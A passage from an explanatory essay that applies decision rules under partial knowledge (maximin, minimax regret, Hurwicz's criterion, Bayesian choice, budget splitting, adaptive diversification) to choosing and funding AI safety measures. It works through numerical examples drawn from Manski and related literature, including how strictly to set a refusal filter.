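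An analyst of AI safety would have the same problems with much less data. Uhlig had 39 years of monthly figures, while AI incident reporting is recent and patchy, and the models behind the incidents keep changing. Estimating the correlation between monitoring and incidents from a few years of such records would add further uncertainty to the range from 0.6 to 1.67. For most safeguards, comparing deployments that do and don't use them is probably the more practical way to get bounds, as long as someone records which companies adopt them and why.

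## Which rule should pick one measure when the ranges overlap?

Suppose the funder can pay for only one of the three measures, in full. External testing (A) prevents exactly 3 units of harm, protecting model weights (B) prevents between 0 and 7, and shared incident reporting (C) prevents between 0 and 8. None of them is dominated, because each is the best choice in some state. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases like this, but the rules lead to different choices.

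| Units of harm | A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 3 | 0 | 0 | A (maximin) |
| Midpoint of the range | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | C (equal probabilities) |
| Largest regret | 5 | 8 | 7 | A (minimax regret) |

### Worst cases, midpoints and weights

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is best. A is certain to prevent 3 units and the others might prevent nothing, so maximin picks A. It would still pick A if A prevented only 0.1 units and C might prevent 8,000. Without A, maximin would tie B, C and keeping the money, since all three have a worst result of zero. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, would remove dominated options before applying any rule, which would eliminate keeping the money but leave B and C tied.

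The equal-probability rule treats all values in a range as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average, here C. But the result can depend on which quantity's values the funder treats as equally likely. Suppose C prevents 8*s*² units, where *s* is the share of companies that contribute reports. If all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average of *s*² is one third. C then averages only 2.7 units and the rule picks B, even though the range for C is still 0 to 8.

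In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a rule that looks at both ends of the range. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes its origin in a series of short notes on choices where evidence is extremely sparse. The rule gives the best case a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and the worst case the remaining weight:

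score = *α* × best result + (1 − *α*) × worst result.

A scores 3, B scores 7*α* and C scores 8*α*. C wins if *α* is above 0.375, and A wins if it is below. B never wins, because C has the same worst case and a better best case. The weight makes the funder's optimism explicit, but no evidence about AI safety can show what it should be. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes, so if new research suggested that C would probably prevent about 1 unit, the scores would not change as long as 8 remained possible.

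Maximality is more permissive. It allows any option that no single alternative beats in every state, so the funder may choose A, B or C. It would exclude a fourth measure that prevented exactly 2 units, because A is better in every state. It would also exclude B if new research showed that B could prevent at most 2.5 units. Manski similarly regards the choice of any undominated option as rational and declines to prescribe a rule for choosing among them, so the funder would still have to decide which one to pick.

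### Minimax regret

For each measure, the funder finds the state in which it falls furthest behind the best alternative. That gap is the measure's largest regret, and minimax regret picks the measure for which it is smallest.

- A falls furthest behind when C prevents 8 units. Its regret is then 8 − 3 = 5.
- B falls furthest behind when it prevents nothing and C prevents 8, for a regret of 8.
- C falls furthest behind when it prevents nothing and B prevents 7, for a regret of 7.

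Like maximin, minimax regret picks A, but it does so because A is never more than 5 units worse than the best choice. Manski favours minimax regret because an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every state. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) interprets the largest regret as the largest bill a policymaker could face if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

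The rule can also help a committee whose members assign different probabilities to the outcomes. A's maximum regret is 5, so its expected regret can't be higher than that, whatever probabilities a member assigns. A member who thinks B will fail and C will succeed would expect to lose up to 8 units by choosing B.

Opocher repeats the common complaint that the worst case may be implausible. A's regret is 5 only if C prevents the full 8 units, and the rule gives that case full weight however unlikely it seems.

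Regret also depends on which combinations of effects are possible, whereas maximin, midpoints and Hurwicz's scores use only the separate ranges. B and C vary independently in this example. Suppose instead that they rose and fell together, so that C always prevented 8/7 as much as B. C could then never fall behind B, and its largest regret would be 3, when both prevented nothing. Minimax regret would pick C. (B's largest regret would also be 3, but C would dominate it.)

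Minimax regret needs upper limits. If the funder knows only that B and C do no harm, either might prevent any amount, so all three measures have an infinite largest regret and the rule can't rank them. The ranges for B and C also have no midpoints, and their Hurwicz scores are infinite unless *α* is zero. Maximin still picks A, but only because the funder knows A's exact size. If the funder knew only that A helped, maximin would give a tie at zero.

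A different problem arises when only some measures have a known upper limit. If B can prevent at most 7 units and C has no known limit, the largest regret is infinite for A and B but 7 for C. Minimax regret then picks C only because nobody could set a limit on it. More generally, if C can prevent at most *u* units, with *u* at least 7, A's largest regret is *u* − 3 and C's is still 7, so the choice switches from A to C once *u* passes 10. A funder who sets C's limit at 8 should therefore be able to defend that number against someone who proposes 11. One defensible limit is the total harm that a measure addresses. For example, protecting model weights can't prevent more harm than stolen weights would cause.

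### When an option that nobody picks changes the choice

With only A and B to choose from, A's largest regret is 7 − 3 = 4 and B's is 3, so minimax regret picks B. Adding C to the list switches the choice to A, even though the funder has learned nothing new about A or B and does not fund C. Decision theorists call this menu dependence.

| On the list | Largest regrets | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 4, B 3 | B |
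| A and C | A 5, C 3 | C |
| B and C | B 8, C 7 | C |
| A, B and C | A 5, B 8, C 7 | A |

In pairwise comparisons, C beats both A and B, and B beats A, but A wins when all three are on the list. This happens because B and C each increase how far the other can fall behind. C can fall at most 3 units behind when A is the only alternative, but 7 units behind when B is also available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought that the presence of an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Menu dependence matters because whoever draws up the shortlist can influence the result. Someone who favors external testing but expects weight protection to win can nominate incident reporting to change the result. The list can also change by accident. If the funder chooses A and the team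 behind C then disbands, minimax regret switches to B.

Leonard Savage, who helped to develop minimax regret in 1951, later lost faith in minimax rules. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) put them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical schools that avoid personal probabilities. He had come to think that careful study of which rules are admissible (undominated) leads almost inevitably to such probabilities. A funder who has personal probabilities can maximise expected benefit, and the choice between A and B then never depends on whether C is also an option.

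Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity. The logic is easiest to see for someone with a single set of probabilities, for whom

expected regret = expected best result − expected result of the chosen option.

The expected best result is the same whichever option the person chooses. Adding C to the list may raise it, but this raises the expected regret of A and B equally, so their order doesn't change. Among people who minimise regret, therefore, only those without a single set of probabilities can show menu dependence. An advocate could still influence their choice by manipulating the shortlist.

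Manski replies that menu dependence isn't a fault. He points out that Chernoff argued only that a reasonable rule should not have this property, and never that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. A decision maker wants to do well in the choice she actually faces, and what she would have chosen from some other list is irrelevant.

Manski applies the same reasoning to transitivity, the requirement that someone who chooses corn over soy and soy over nothing should also choose corn over nothing. He imagines a farmer with three identical fields. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. In some seasons a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1, and in others corn loses 1 and soy earns 2. Choosing corn, soy and nothing, in that order, violates transitivity but earns a total of 1 in either kind of season. Every plan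 that satisfies transitivity earns nothing or loses money in one kind of season. Maximin and minimax regret both select a plan that violates transitivity, and it is hard to see what the farmer would gain by satisfying it.

This seems convincing when the list is fixed. If the funder could pay for C, passing up 8 units would be a real loss, and it is reasonable to count it. It is less convincing when interested parties can add to the list, or when nobody is sure what belongs on it. A funder that uses minimax regret should at least settle the list before anyone estimates the ranges, and include every measure it could fund.

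Maximin doesn't depend on the menu in this way, but it has a comparable fault. Suppose there are two states, and B prevents nothing in one and 7 units in the other. A prevents 3 in both, so maximin picks A. Now suppose a new law prevents another 10 units in the state where B is useless, whatever the funder does. The totals are then 13 and 3 with A, and 10 and 7 with B, so maximin switches to B. Yet the law doesn't change the difference between A and B in either state, so every regret stays the same. Puppe and Schlag (2006) similarly describe a central objection to maximin, which is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, regardless of how low they are.

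Every rule may have some such fault. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a good rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has them all. A repeated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only in problems that meet certain conditions. Nordbrock gives examples to show that these conditions are necessary.

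### Putting probabilities on the states

The Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to the states and chooses the measure with the highest expected benefit. It always gives an answer, except in ties, and the answer doesn't depend on the unchosen measures. The funder can apply it by estimating only the average effect of each measure, without having to assign a probability to every state.

Suppose that C has a probability *p* of failing completely, and that otherwise all values from 0 to 8 are equally likely. Its average is then 4(1 − *p*), which is more than A's 3 units if *p* is below 25%. The funder can therefore choose between A and C by asking whether more than a quarter of such reporting schemes fail completely. People who know how similar schemes have fared in other industries could usefully debate this. Under maximin or minimax regret, their knowledge would affect the choice only if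 it changed the range.

The Bayesian approach needs credible probabilities, which are hard to find. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, objects that the usual arguments for the approach concern consistency and don't address whether a planner's probabilities are realistic.

New data would normally correct her, but data never update some parts of a prior, as with the prior hidden in Uhlig's random draws. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) point out in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* that the decision can therefore depend on the prior even in a very large sample.

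The trial that covered 60% of companies found an average benefit of 5 units, so the average for all companies is 3 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the unknown average, from 0 to 10, in the other 40%. If a rival measure is certain to provide a benefit of 4.5 units per company, the tested measure is better only if *x* is above 3.75. An optimist who expects *x* to be 6 estimates an average benefit of 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 and chooses the tested measure. A pessimist who expects 2 estimates 3.8 and chooses the rival. More data from the tested companies would not settle their disagreement. If they assumed that untested companies resemble tested ones to some degree, the trial would affect their estimates of *x*, but it couldn't show whether the assumption was right.

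Christensen and colleagues propose averaging over the uncertainty that data can reduce and guarding against the largest regret for the rest. For a yes-or-no decision about a new policy, the analyst generates many plausible sets of values for the quantities in the data and calculates the range of possible effects for each set. The largest regret from rejecting the policy is the upper end of that range, if it is positive. The largest regret from adopting it is the size of the lower end, if that is negative. She averages each of these regrets across the sets and adopts the policy if the average is larger for rejecting it.

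This can lead to a different decision from putting the best estimates into the formula. It did for some groups when Christensen and colleagues used 14 trials of job training to decide whether to offer a programme to young people in Germany.

Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study a related compromise, with a single prior for what the data can reveal and every possible prior for what they can't. They find that the best rule may be to choose by tossing a weighted coin, even after seeing the data, although tossing a coin never helps when a single prior covers everything.

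### When the ranges come from noisy data

So far the funder has known the ends of each range, but in practice an analyst usually has to estimate them. Suppose a company is considering replacing its present safeguard with a new one. A trial in other companies estimates the average gain from switching, with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 1 unit. The gain in this company may differ from the true trial average by up to 5 units either way. If the true average is 2, the company's gain lies between −3 and 7. Both safeguards may well reduce harm, but the company doesn't know which would reduce it more.

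In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove several theorems about such problems. A decision rule sets a probability of switching for every estimate the trial might produce. Before seeing the estimate, the company judges the rule by its average result.

They prove that every decision rule is admissible, including absurd ones such as switching only when the estimate is strongly negative. Suppose that some rule D′ dominated another rule D. If the trial average is 2, the company's gain could be positive or negative. Where it is positive, D′ must lead the company to switch at least as often as D does, or D′ would be worse. Where it is negative, D′ must lead to switching at most as often. The trial produces the same distribution of estimates in both cases, so the two rules must lead to switching equally often. The same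 argument works for every trial average between −5 and 5. With normal errors, two rules that lead to switching equally often at every trial average in an interval are the same rule, so D′ can't dominate D.

Dominance would be far more useful if enough data would reveal the company's own gain. In the simplest problems of that kind, it eliminates every rule except those that switch when the estimate exceeds some threshold. Dominance would also eliminate more rules if the errors were bounded, which normal errors are not. If no error could exceed 1 unit, for example, an estimate above 6 would prove that the gain was positive, and a rule that ignored the proof would be dominated.

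Under maximin, the company chooses the rule with the best worst-case average result. That rule is to keep the present safeguard whatever the trial finds, even if the estimate is 50. The new safeguard might be worse, and if it is, any rule with some chance of switching does worse on average than never switching. The theorem requires that the present safeguard's worst result can occur in a state where switching brings no gain. This holds whenever the company knows how well its present safeguard works and switching might not help.

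Minimax regret uses the data. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives an exact minimax regret rule for a broad class of these problems and applies it to a programme in Burkina Faso that had ranked 293 villages and built schools in 132 of them. Under plausible assumptions, applying the rule led to a decision not to build schools in the highest-ranked 20% of the villages that had not received one.

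In the company's problem, the rule depends on how far the company's own gain could be from the trial average. If the difference can't exceed √(π/2) standard errors (about 1.25), the company should switch whenever the estimate is positive. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that above this limit there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which sometimes leave the decision to chance. Here the difference can be 5 standard errors, which is well above the limit, and a larger trial would increase that number by shrinking the standard error.

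Chance helps because switching only after a positive estimate can go badly wrong. Suppose that the trial average is −1.1 but the company's own gain is 3.9. The estimate will be negative 86% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.86 × 3.9 = 3.4. Now suppose that, for an estimate *y* between −5 and 5, the company switches with probability (5 + *y*)/10. If the trial average is *m* and the company's gain is as high as possible, at 5 + *m*, the expected regret is almost exactly

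(5 + *m*) × (5 − *m*)/10 = (25 − *m*²)/10.

This is never more than 2.5, and the case with the lowest possible gain is symmetrical. No rule can guarantee less. When the trial average is zero, the company's gain could be 5 or −5, and the estimates don't indicate which.

Montiel Olea and colleagues call this linear rule least randomising. An older minimax-regret rule follows a smooth curve instead, and switches with probability Φ(*y*/3.86), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Any weighted average of the two is also a minimax-regret rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

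| Estimated gain | Switch if positive | Smooth rule | Least-randomising rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Largest expected regret, in units | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The claim that all minimax-regret rules involve chance applies only to rules whose probability of switching never falls as the estimate rises. A company could avoid flipping a coin by basing its decision on, say, whether the last decimal digit of the estimate is odd, but that digit is effectively as random as a coin flip.

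For a difference of up to *k* units and a standard error of *σ*, the least-randomising rule leaves the decision to chance only when the estimate lies between −*ρ* and *ρ*, where *ρ* is the positive solution of

*ρ* = *k*(1 − 2Φ(−*ρ*/*σ*)).

With *k* = 5 and *σ* = 1, *ρ* is almost exactly 5. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every other minimax-regret rule in a broad class, including all the known ones, randomises over a wider span of estimates. The least-randomising rule is also easier to explain. The company definitely switches if the whole estimated range for its gain is above zero, and definitely doesn't if the whole range is below zero. Under the smooth rule, it would randomise however good the estimate was.

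A coin toss may still be hard to defend to a board or a regulator. The limit of 2.5 units applies to the average regret over many tosses, so a company that tosses once and loses may have much more regret than that. A company with many deployments could instead use each measure in its percentage of them, which amounts to splitting the budget.

The least-randomising rule also shows how much hidden difference a company can tolerate before it needs to hedge at all. For a positive estimate *y*, it should switch outright as long as *k* is no more than

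*y*/(2Φ(*y*/*σ*) − 1).

With a standard error of 1 and an estimated gain of 0.5, the estimated range includes zero once *k* passes 0.5, but the company should still switch without randomizing until *k* reaches 1.31. With an estimated gain of 2, the range includes zero once *k* passes 2, and the company should switch without randomizing until *k* reaches 2.10. The difference between the two thresholds therefore matters mainly when the estimated gain is small.

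## How should a budget be divided, and how strictly should a measure be applied?

The funder could divide its budget between external testing (A), which prevents exactly 3 units of harm, and protection of model weights (B), which prevents between 0 and 7. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and under this rule dividing the money often beats spending it all on either measure.

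### Two measures

Manski has a simple formula for dividing a budget between two options, A and B. Let *M*(B) be the largest margin by which B could turn out better than A, and *M*(A) the largest margin by which A could turn out better than B. A funder who gives B a share *b* of the budget risks giving B too little if B turns out better, and too much if A does.

- If B is better, the money on A is misplaced, and the largest regret is (1 − *b*) × *M*(B).
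- If A is better, the money on B is misplaced, and the largest regret is *b* × *M*(A).

Giving B more money lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

*b* = *M*(B)/[*M*(A) + *M*(B)].

B could beat A by 7 − 3 = 4 units and lose to it by 3 − 0 = 3, so B gets 4/7 of the budget. The largest regret is then 12/7, or about 1.7 units. It would be 3 units if the whole budget went to B and 4 if it all went to A.

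If B prevents 3.5 units on average, a funder that assigns probabilities to the states would give B the whole budget, because each pound moved from A to B increases the average amount prevented. Such a funder would split the budget only if returns diminish or if it is averse to risk. Minimax regret leads to a split without either condition.

The previous section's rules for noisy trials sometimes required a company to switch completely to a new safeguard. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square each regret before averaging, which penalises large regrets more heavily. Under this criterion, the best rule always divides the population between the old and new treatments. If a trial's estimate is one standard error above zero, and the result is certain to carry over to the target population, the rule gives about 92% of that population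 the new treatment. The share moves towards half as the possible gap between the trial and the target population grows.

### Three or more measures

The same reasoning works for *n* measures whose effects can each lie anywhere between 0 and an upper limit *U*ⱼ, independently of one another. A measure with share *w*ⱼ causes the most regret when it reaches its limit and all the others fail. The regret is then *U*ⱼ(1 − *w*ⱼ). Making this figure equal to some *R* for every measure gives

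*w*ⱼ = 1 − *R*/*U*ⱼ.

The shares must add up to 1, so

*R* = (*n* − 1)/Σ(1/*U*ⱼ).

No other split does better, because lowering the regret for every measure at once would require shares that add up to more than 1. If the formula gives a measure a negative share, that measure's limit is too low to matter, so the funder drops the measure and recalculates the shares.

For B and shared incident reporting (C), with limits of 7 and 8, *R* is 56/15, or about 3.7. B gets 7/15 of the budget and C gets 8/15.

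Adding A, whose effect is exactly 3, does not change the best split of the budget. A gets no money, although it was the minimax-regret choice when the funder could pay for only one of the three measures.

| State | Regret: all on A | Regret: a third on each | Regret: 7/15 on B, 8/15 on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B prevents 7, C prevents 0 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| B prevents 0, C prevents 8 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
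| B and C prevent 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B prevents 7, C prevents 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

A came out ahead in the earlier comparison because it was a hedge, but if the funder can split the money, B and C together are a better hedge. The states that matter most are those in which either B or C reaches its limit and the other fails. Spending the whole budget on A gives 3 units of protection in both states. Spending 8/15 of it on B and 7/15 on C gives 8/15 × 7 = 56/15 units if only B works and 7/15 × 8 = 56/15 units if only C works, which is about 3.7 units in either state.

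Giving A a share *a* of the budget raises the largest regret to at least 56/15 + (11/15)*a*. A would have to prevent more than 56/15 units to justify giving it any of the budget.

However, the funder prevents nothing if B and C both fail. Its regret is then only 3, so minimax regret allows this outcome, but a funder who has to show some result every year may not accept it. A funder using maximin would put everything on A.

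Having more measures to choose from can also make splitting pointless. Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, shows that with three or more undominated options, minimax regret may assign everyone to the same one. For example, let A prevent exactly 5 units and let B and C each prevent anything from 0 to 8. If A gets a share *a* and the others divide the rest equally, the regret when only B or only C works is

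8 − 5*a* − 4(1 − *a*) = 4 − *a*.

This is smallest when A gets the whole budget.

### When nobody can set an upper limit

If the funder knows only that the measures do no harm, regret has no maximum and these formulas don't apply. The funder can still ask what fraction of the best achievable result it is sure to get.

A funder divides a budget among *n* measures whose effects are all zero or more, with at least one above zero. If the best measure would prevent *e* units with the whole budget and gets a share *w*, the funder prevents at least *w* × *e* units, a fraction *w* of the best achievable result. The funder can't count on more, because the other measures may do nothing. It also doesn't know which measure is best, so the fraction it can guarantee is the smallest share it gives to any measure. Because the shares add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/*n*, and it equals 1/*n* only when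 all the shares are equal, so equal shares give the best guarantee.

With three measures the guarantee is a third of the best achievable result, and with 20 it is only 5%.

The rule has a serious flaw because the split depends on how the funder writes the list. If the funder lists A as two measures, "testing for cyber risks" and "testing for biological risks", there are four entries and testing gets half the budget instead of a third. On a list of 20, splitting one entry in two almost doubles its share, from 5% to 9.5%, and applicants for funding would soon notice that they could get more money this way.

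The minimax-regret formula can have the same weakness. If a funder enters C twice and treats the entries as independent, C's total share rises from 8/15 to 8/11. The share returns to 8/15 once the funder recognises that the two entries always succeed or fail together and rules out the states in which only one works. A funder using equal shares can avoid the problem by grouping measures that depend on the same mechanism before dividing the money. But people can reasonably disagree about how to group the measures, and knowing that every measure helps doesn't resolve that disagreement.

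### How equal weights have done elsewhere

Psychologists have found that equal weights work surprisingly well for making predictions. Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining information, such as test scores and college grades, to predict an outcome. Human judges combined the information in their heads. Regression found the weights that best fitted past cases. One cruder method used equal weights, and another used random weights with only the direction of each predictor fixed in advance. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of the five tasks.

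| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois (90 students) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers (111 students) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows and better than regression in three. Regression was clearly better in the first row, which had 861 patients and only 11 test scores to weight. Dawes reports that regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights, and the data on students' grades had only nine per predictor.

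One reason is that moderate errors in the weights barely change a prediction. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8, even though each gives double weight to a different variable.

Dawes describes a case that is good evidence for equal weights when a committee scores proposals on several criteria. Denver's police, city council and civil liberties groups disagreed about which bullet officers should use. Researchers had experts rate the bullets on stopping power and two kinds of danger, then weighted the three criteria equally. The council accepted the result, a bullet that was more effective and less likely to injure than the existing one.

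Dawes's work is weaker evidence for dividing a budget equally. His method requires the analyst to standardise the predictors first, so that a typical difference in one counts as much as a typical difference in another. Nobody can standardise the effects of safety measures without knowing roughly how large those effects are.

Investment is a closer comparison, because investors also divide money among options with uncertain returns. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 portfolio-choice models on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than putting an equal amount into each asset. The models had to estimate average returns and how the assets moved together, and the errors in these estimates outweighed the gains from optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 US assets, the standard model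 would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split.

Equal shares remained hard to beat in later tests. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset. The standard model had a Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) of 0.42 on one dataset, compared with 0.19 for equal shares, but 0.06 on another, compared with 0.22.

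Whether optimisation beats equal shares also depends on the type of choice. Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, found that optimisation was better for dividing money among broad classes of assets, and equal shares for picking stocks. According to Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, equal shares become optimal as the number of assets grows if a single common factor drives returns and the other risks average out. They also found that, with few assets, a mix of equal shares and an estimated portfolio could beat equal shares alone.

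*Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) finds that equal shares come close to the best portfolio when the market prices assets correctly, but that optimisation can do better when it doesn't. Investors looking for bargains tend to correct mispricing, but nobody does this for AI safety measures. That may be the most important difference for a funder, because it means one measure could easily prevent 100 times as much harm per pound as another. Equal shares are a reasonable default when measures look about equally promising, but not when there is evidence that one is much better.

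### Learning from a split

A split can also work as an experiment. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease, "x-pox", that infects everyone. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is deadly. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either plan. But if the disease arrives in two waves, splitting the first wave between the treatments shows which one works, so everyone in the second wave survives.

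He calls this adaptive diversification. In each period, the planner calculates the minimax-regret split from what is known at the time, observes the results and calculates again. His main example is a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4. When one option's result is known to be *W* and the other's lies between *L* and *U*, the formula for two options becomes

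share of the new option = (*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*).

The first share is therefore (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5%. A year later, 90% of the first pupils in the programme have completed a grade. Their final average must be at least 0.9 grades, and it can't exceed 3.9, because 10% have already missed one.

| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils in the programme |
|---|---|---|
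| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The programme's share rises every year even though its best possible result falls, because its worst possible result improves faster. The same could happen to B. If a year's results showed that B prevents between 2 and 6 units, it could prevent at most 3 units more than A and at most 1 unit fewer, so its share would rise from 57% to 75%.

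Adaptive diversification differs from the usual practice of running a small trial and keeping the old policy unless the new one passes a statistical test. Drug trials typically give a new treatment to two or three thousand people, out of perhaps millions who might benefit, and often measure proxies over a short period. Under Manski's plan, a large share of the population gets the new treatment from the start, and the planner follows the outcomes that matter. No group has to sacrifice itself for later ones, because each split is the best available by minimax regret at the time.

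*Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Adaptive Diversification and Deterrence* (Manski, 2015) extends the idea to regulators, who could approve some applications at random and learn from the results. The approval rate would also affect who applies, so a regulator might set it to encourage useful projects and deter harmful ones.

An AI developer could apply a new safeguard to randomly chosen customers and compare their incidents with everyone else's. Such a trial is useful only if results arrive soon enough to act on. It could improve defences against everyday fraud within months, but it would reveal almost nothing about rare catastrophes. A funder that simply splits its money between two measures learns much less than the developer, because it has no comparison group.

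### When splitting is a mistake

All these calculations assume that half the money buys half the effect. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) finds that minimax regret splits a population between an existing policy and a new one of uncertain value, but it makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for moral objections that don't depend on the results.

In the funder's example, splitting the budget is better than funding B alone unless fixed costs are quite large. If starting either A or B uses up a fraction *f* of the budget, the largest regret is 12/7 + 9*f*/7 for the best split and 3(1 − *f*) for funding B alone, so splitting is better as long as *f* is below 30%.

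Thresholds can do more damage. B might achieve nothing with less than 80% of the budget, because a thief will find whatever the company left unprotected. Giving B the usual 4/7 would then waste that money. The funder should give B exactly 80% and A the rest, for a largest regret of 2.4. If B needed the entire budget, the funder would have to choose one measure.

Some measures have to cover everyone. Manski's example is climate policy. Governments could regulate some emitters strictly and others loosely, but everyone would still live with the same climate. Similarly, if several data centres hold copies of the same model weights and only half are protected, a thief can still steal the weights from any of the others.

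The moral objection is that people in the same position should get the same treatment. A regulator that imposed strict rules on a random half of AI companies would give every company the same chance of facing them but would then treat the companies unequally. Manski points out that societies already accept this in random tax audits, jury service and clinical trials. Companies may still object, and so may customers of the companies under looser rules.

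(Measures can also interfere with one another or do more together than apart, which the next section takes up.)

### Choosing how strict to be

Deciding how strictly to apply a measure raises a similar problem. Doctors have to choose a drug's dose, and a higher dose usually increases both the benefits and the side effects. Yet drug companies often test just one dose against a placebo or an existing treatment. For cancer drugs, it is often the highest dose patients can tolerate. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (Manski, 2023) cites modelling which suggests that companies could at least halve the doses in some immunotherapy trials without making the drugs less effective.

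He shows how to get bounds for an untested dose by assuming monotone response for both outcomes, which means that a higher dose never undoes a benefit or removes a side effect that a patient would have on a lower dose.

In his illustration, a healthy patient scores 1, disease subtracts 0.75 and side effects subtract 0.25. A trial compares no treatment with a full dose. Without treatment, 75% of patients have the disease and none have side effects, for an average score of 0.44. On the full dose, 25% have the disease and 67% have side effects, for an average of 0.65. On an untested half dose, the disease rate must lie between 25% and 75%, and the side-effect rate between 0% and 67%. The average score is therefore between 0.27 and 0.81.

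| Dose | Score | Largest regret | Score if the full dose costs 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.27 to 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Full | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

If the drug costs nothing, a doctor who uses minimax regret prescribes the full dose. If the full dose has a cost equivalent to 0.30 and the half dose is free, the doctor prescribes the half dose, which nobody has tested. A doctor who uses maximin would not prescribe the half dose in either case, because its worst score is below that of no treatment. In the second case, a health agency with many patients could lower the largest regret from 0.17 to 0.12 by giving 69% of them the half dose and the rest no treatment.

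Manski sees the same structure in pesticides, which protect crops but damage the environment, and in police searches, which may prevent crime but intrude on innocent people. A filter that makes an AI model refuse dangerous requests also has this structure. Many such filters could give each request a risk score and refuse everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. A strict setting would refuse every request that a medium one refuses, so monotone response holds by design as long as users don't change their behaviour.

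In an invented example, a developer has tested its filter switched off and at a strict setting, but not at a medium one. Compared with no filter, the strict setting prevents harm worth *H*, loses *F* through refusals of harmless requests, and costs another *K* for staff to review appeals. The medium setting needs no such staff. It might prevent all of the same harm with no false refusals, or none of the harm with all of the false refusals, so its net benefit lies between −*F* and *H*. The largest regrets are

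- filter off: *H*;
- medium: the larger of *F* and *H* − *K*;
- strict: *F* + *K*.

With *H* = 80, *F* = 50 and *K* = 20, these regrets come to 80, 60 and 70, so minimax regret picks the untested medium setting. The strict setting is the better of the two tested ones, with a net benefit of 10. Without the cost of appeals, the regrets would be 80, 80 and 50, and the developer should choose the strict setting. In general, the medium setting wins only if *F* is less than *H* and *K* is more than half the difference between them, so the strict setting must have some extra cost that the medium one avoids.

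The developer could also randomly assign 54% of users to the medium setting and the rest to the strict one. That would cut the largest regret from 60 to about 32 and produce evidence about the medium setting.

A cheaper first step is to run the medium setting on stored requests and count the harmless ones it would refuse. If the loss from those refusals turned out to be only 10, the medium setting's net benefit would lie between −10 and 70, and its largest regret would fall from 60 to 20. The developer could then choose it with much more confidence, even without knowing how much harm it prevents.

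## Do the benefits of several safeguards add up?

The calculations for splitting a budget assumed that each measure prevents the same amount of harm whether or not the funder also pays for the others. But safeguards often affect one another, especially when they protect the same AI system.

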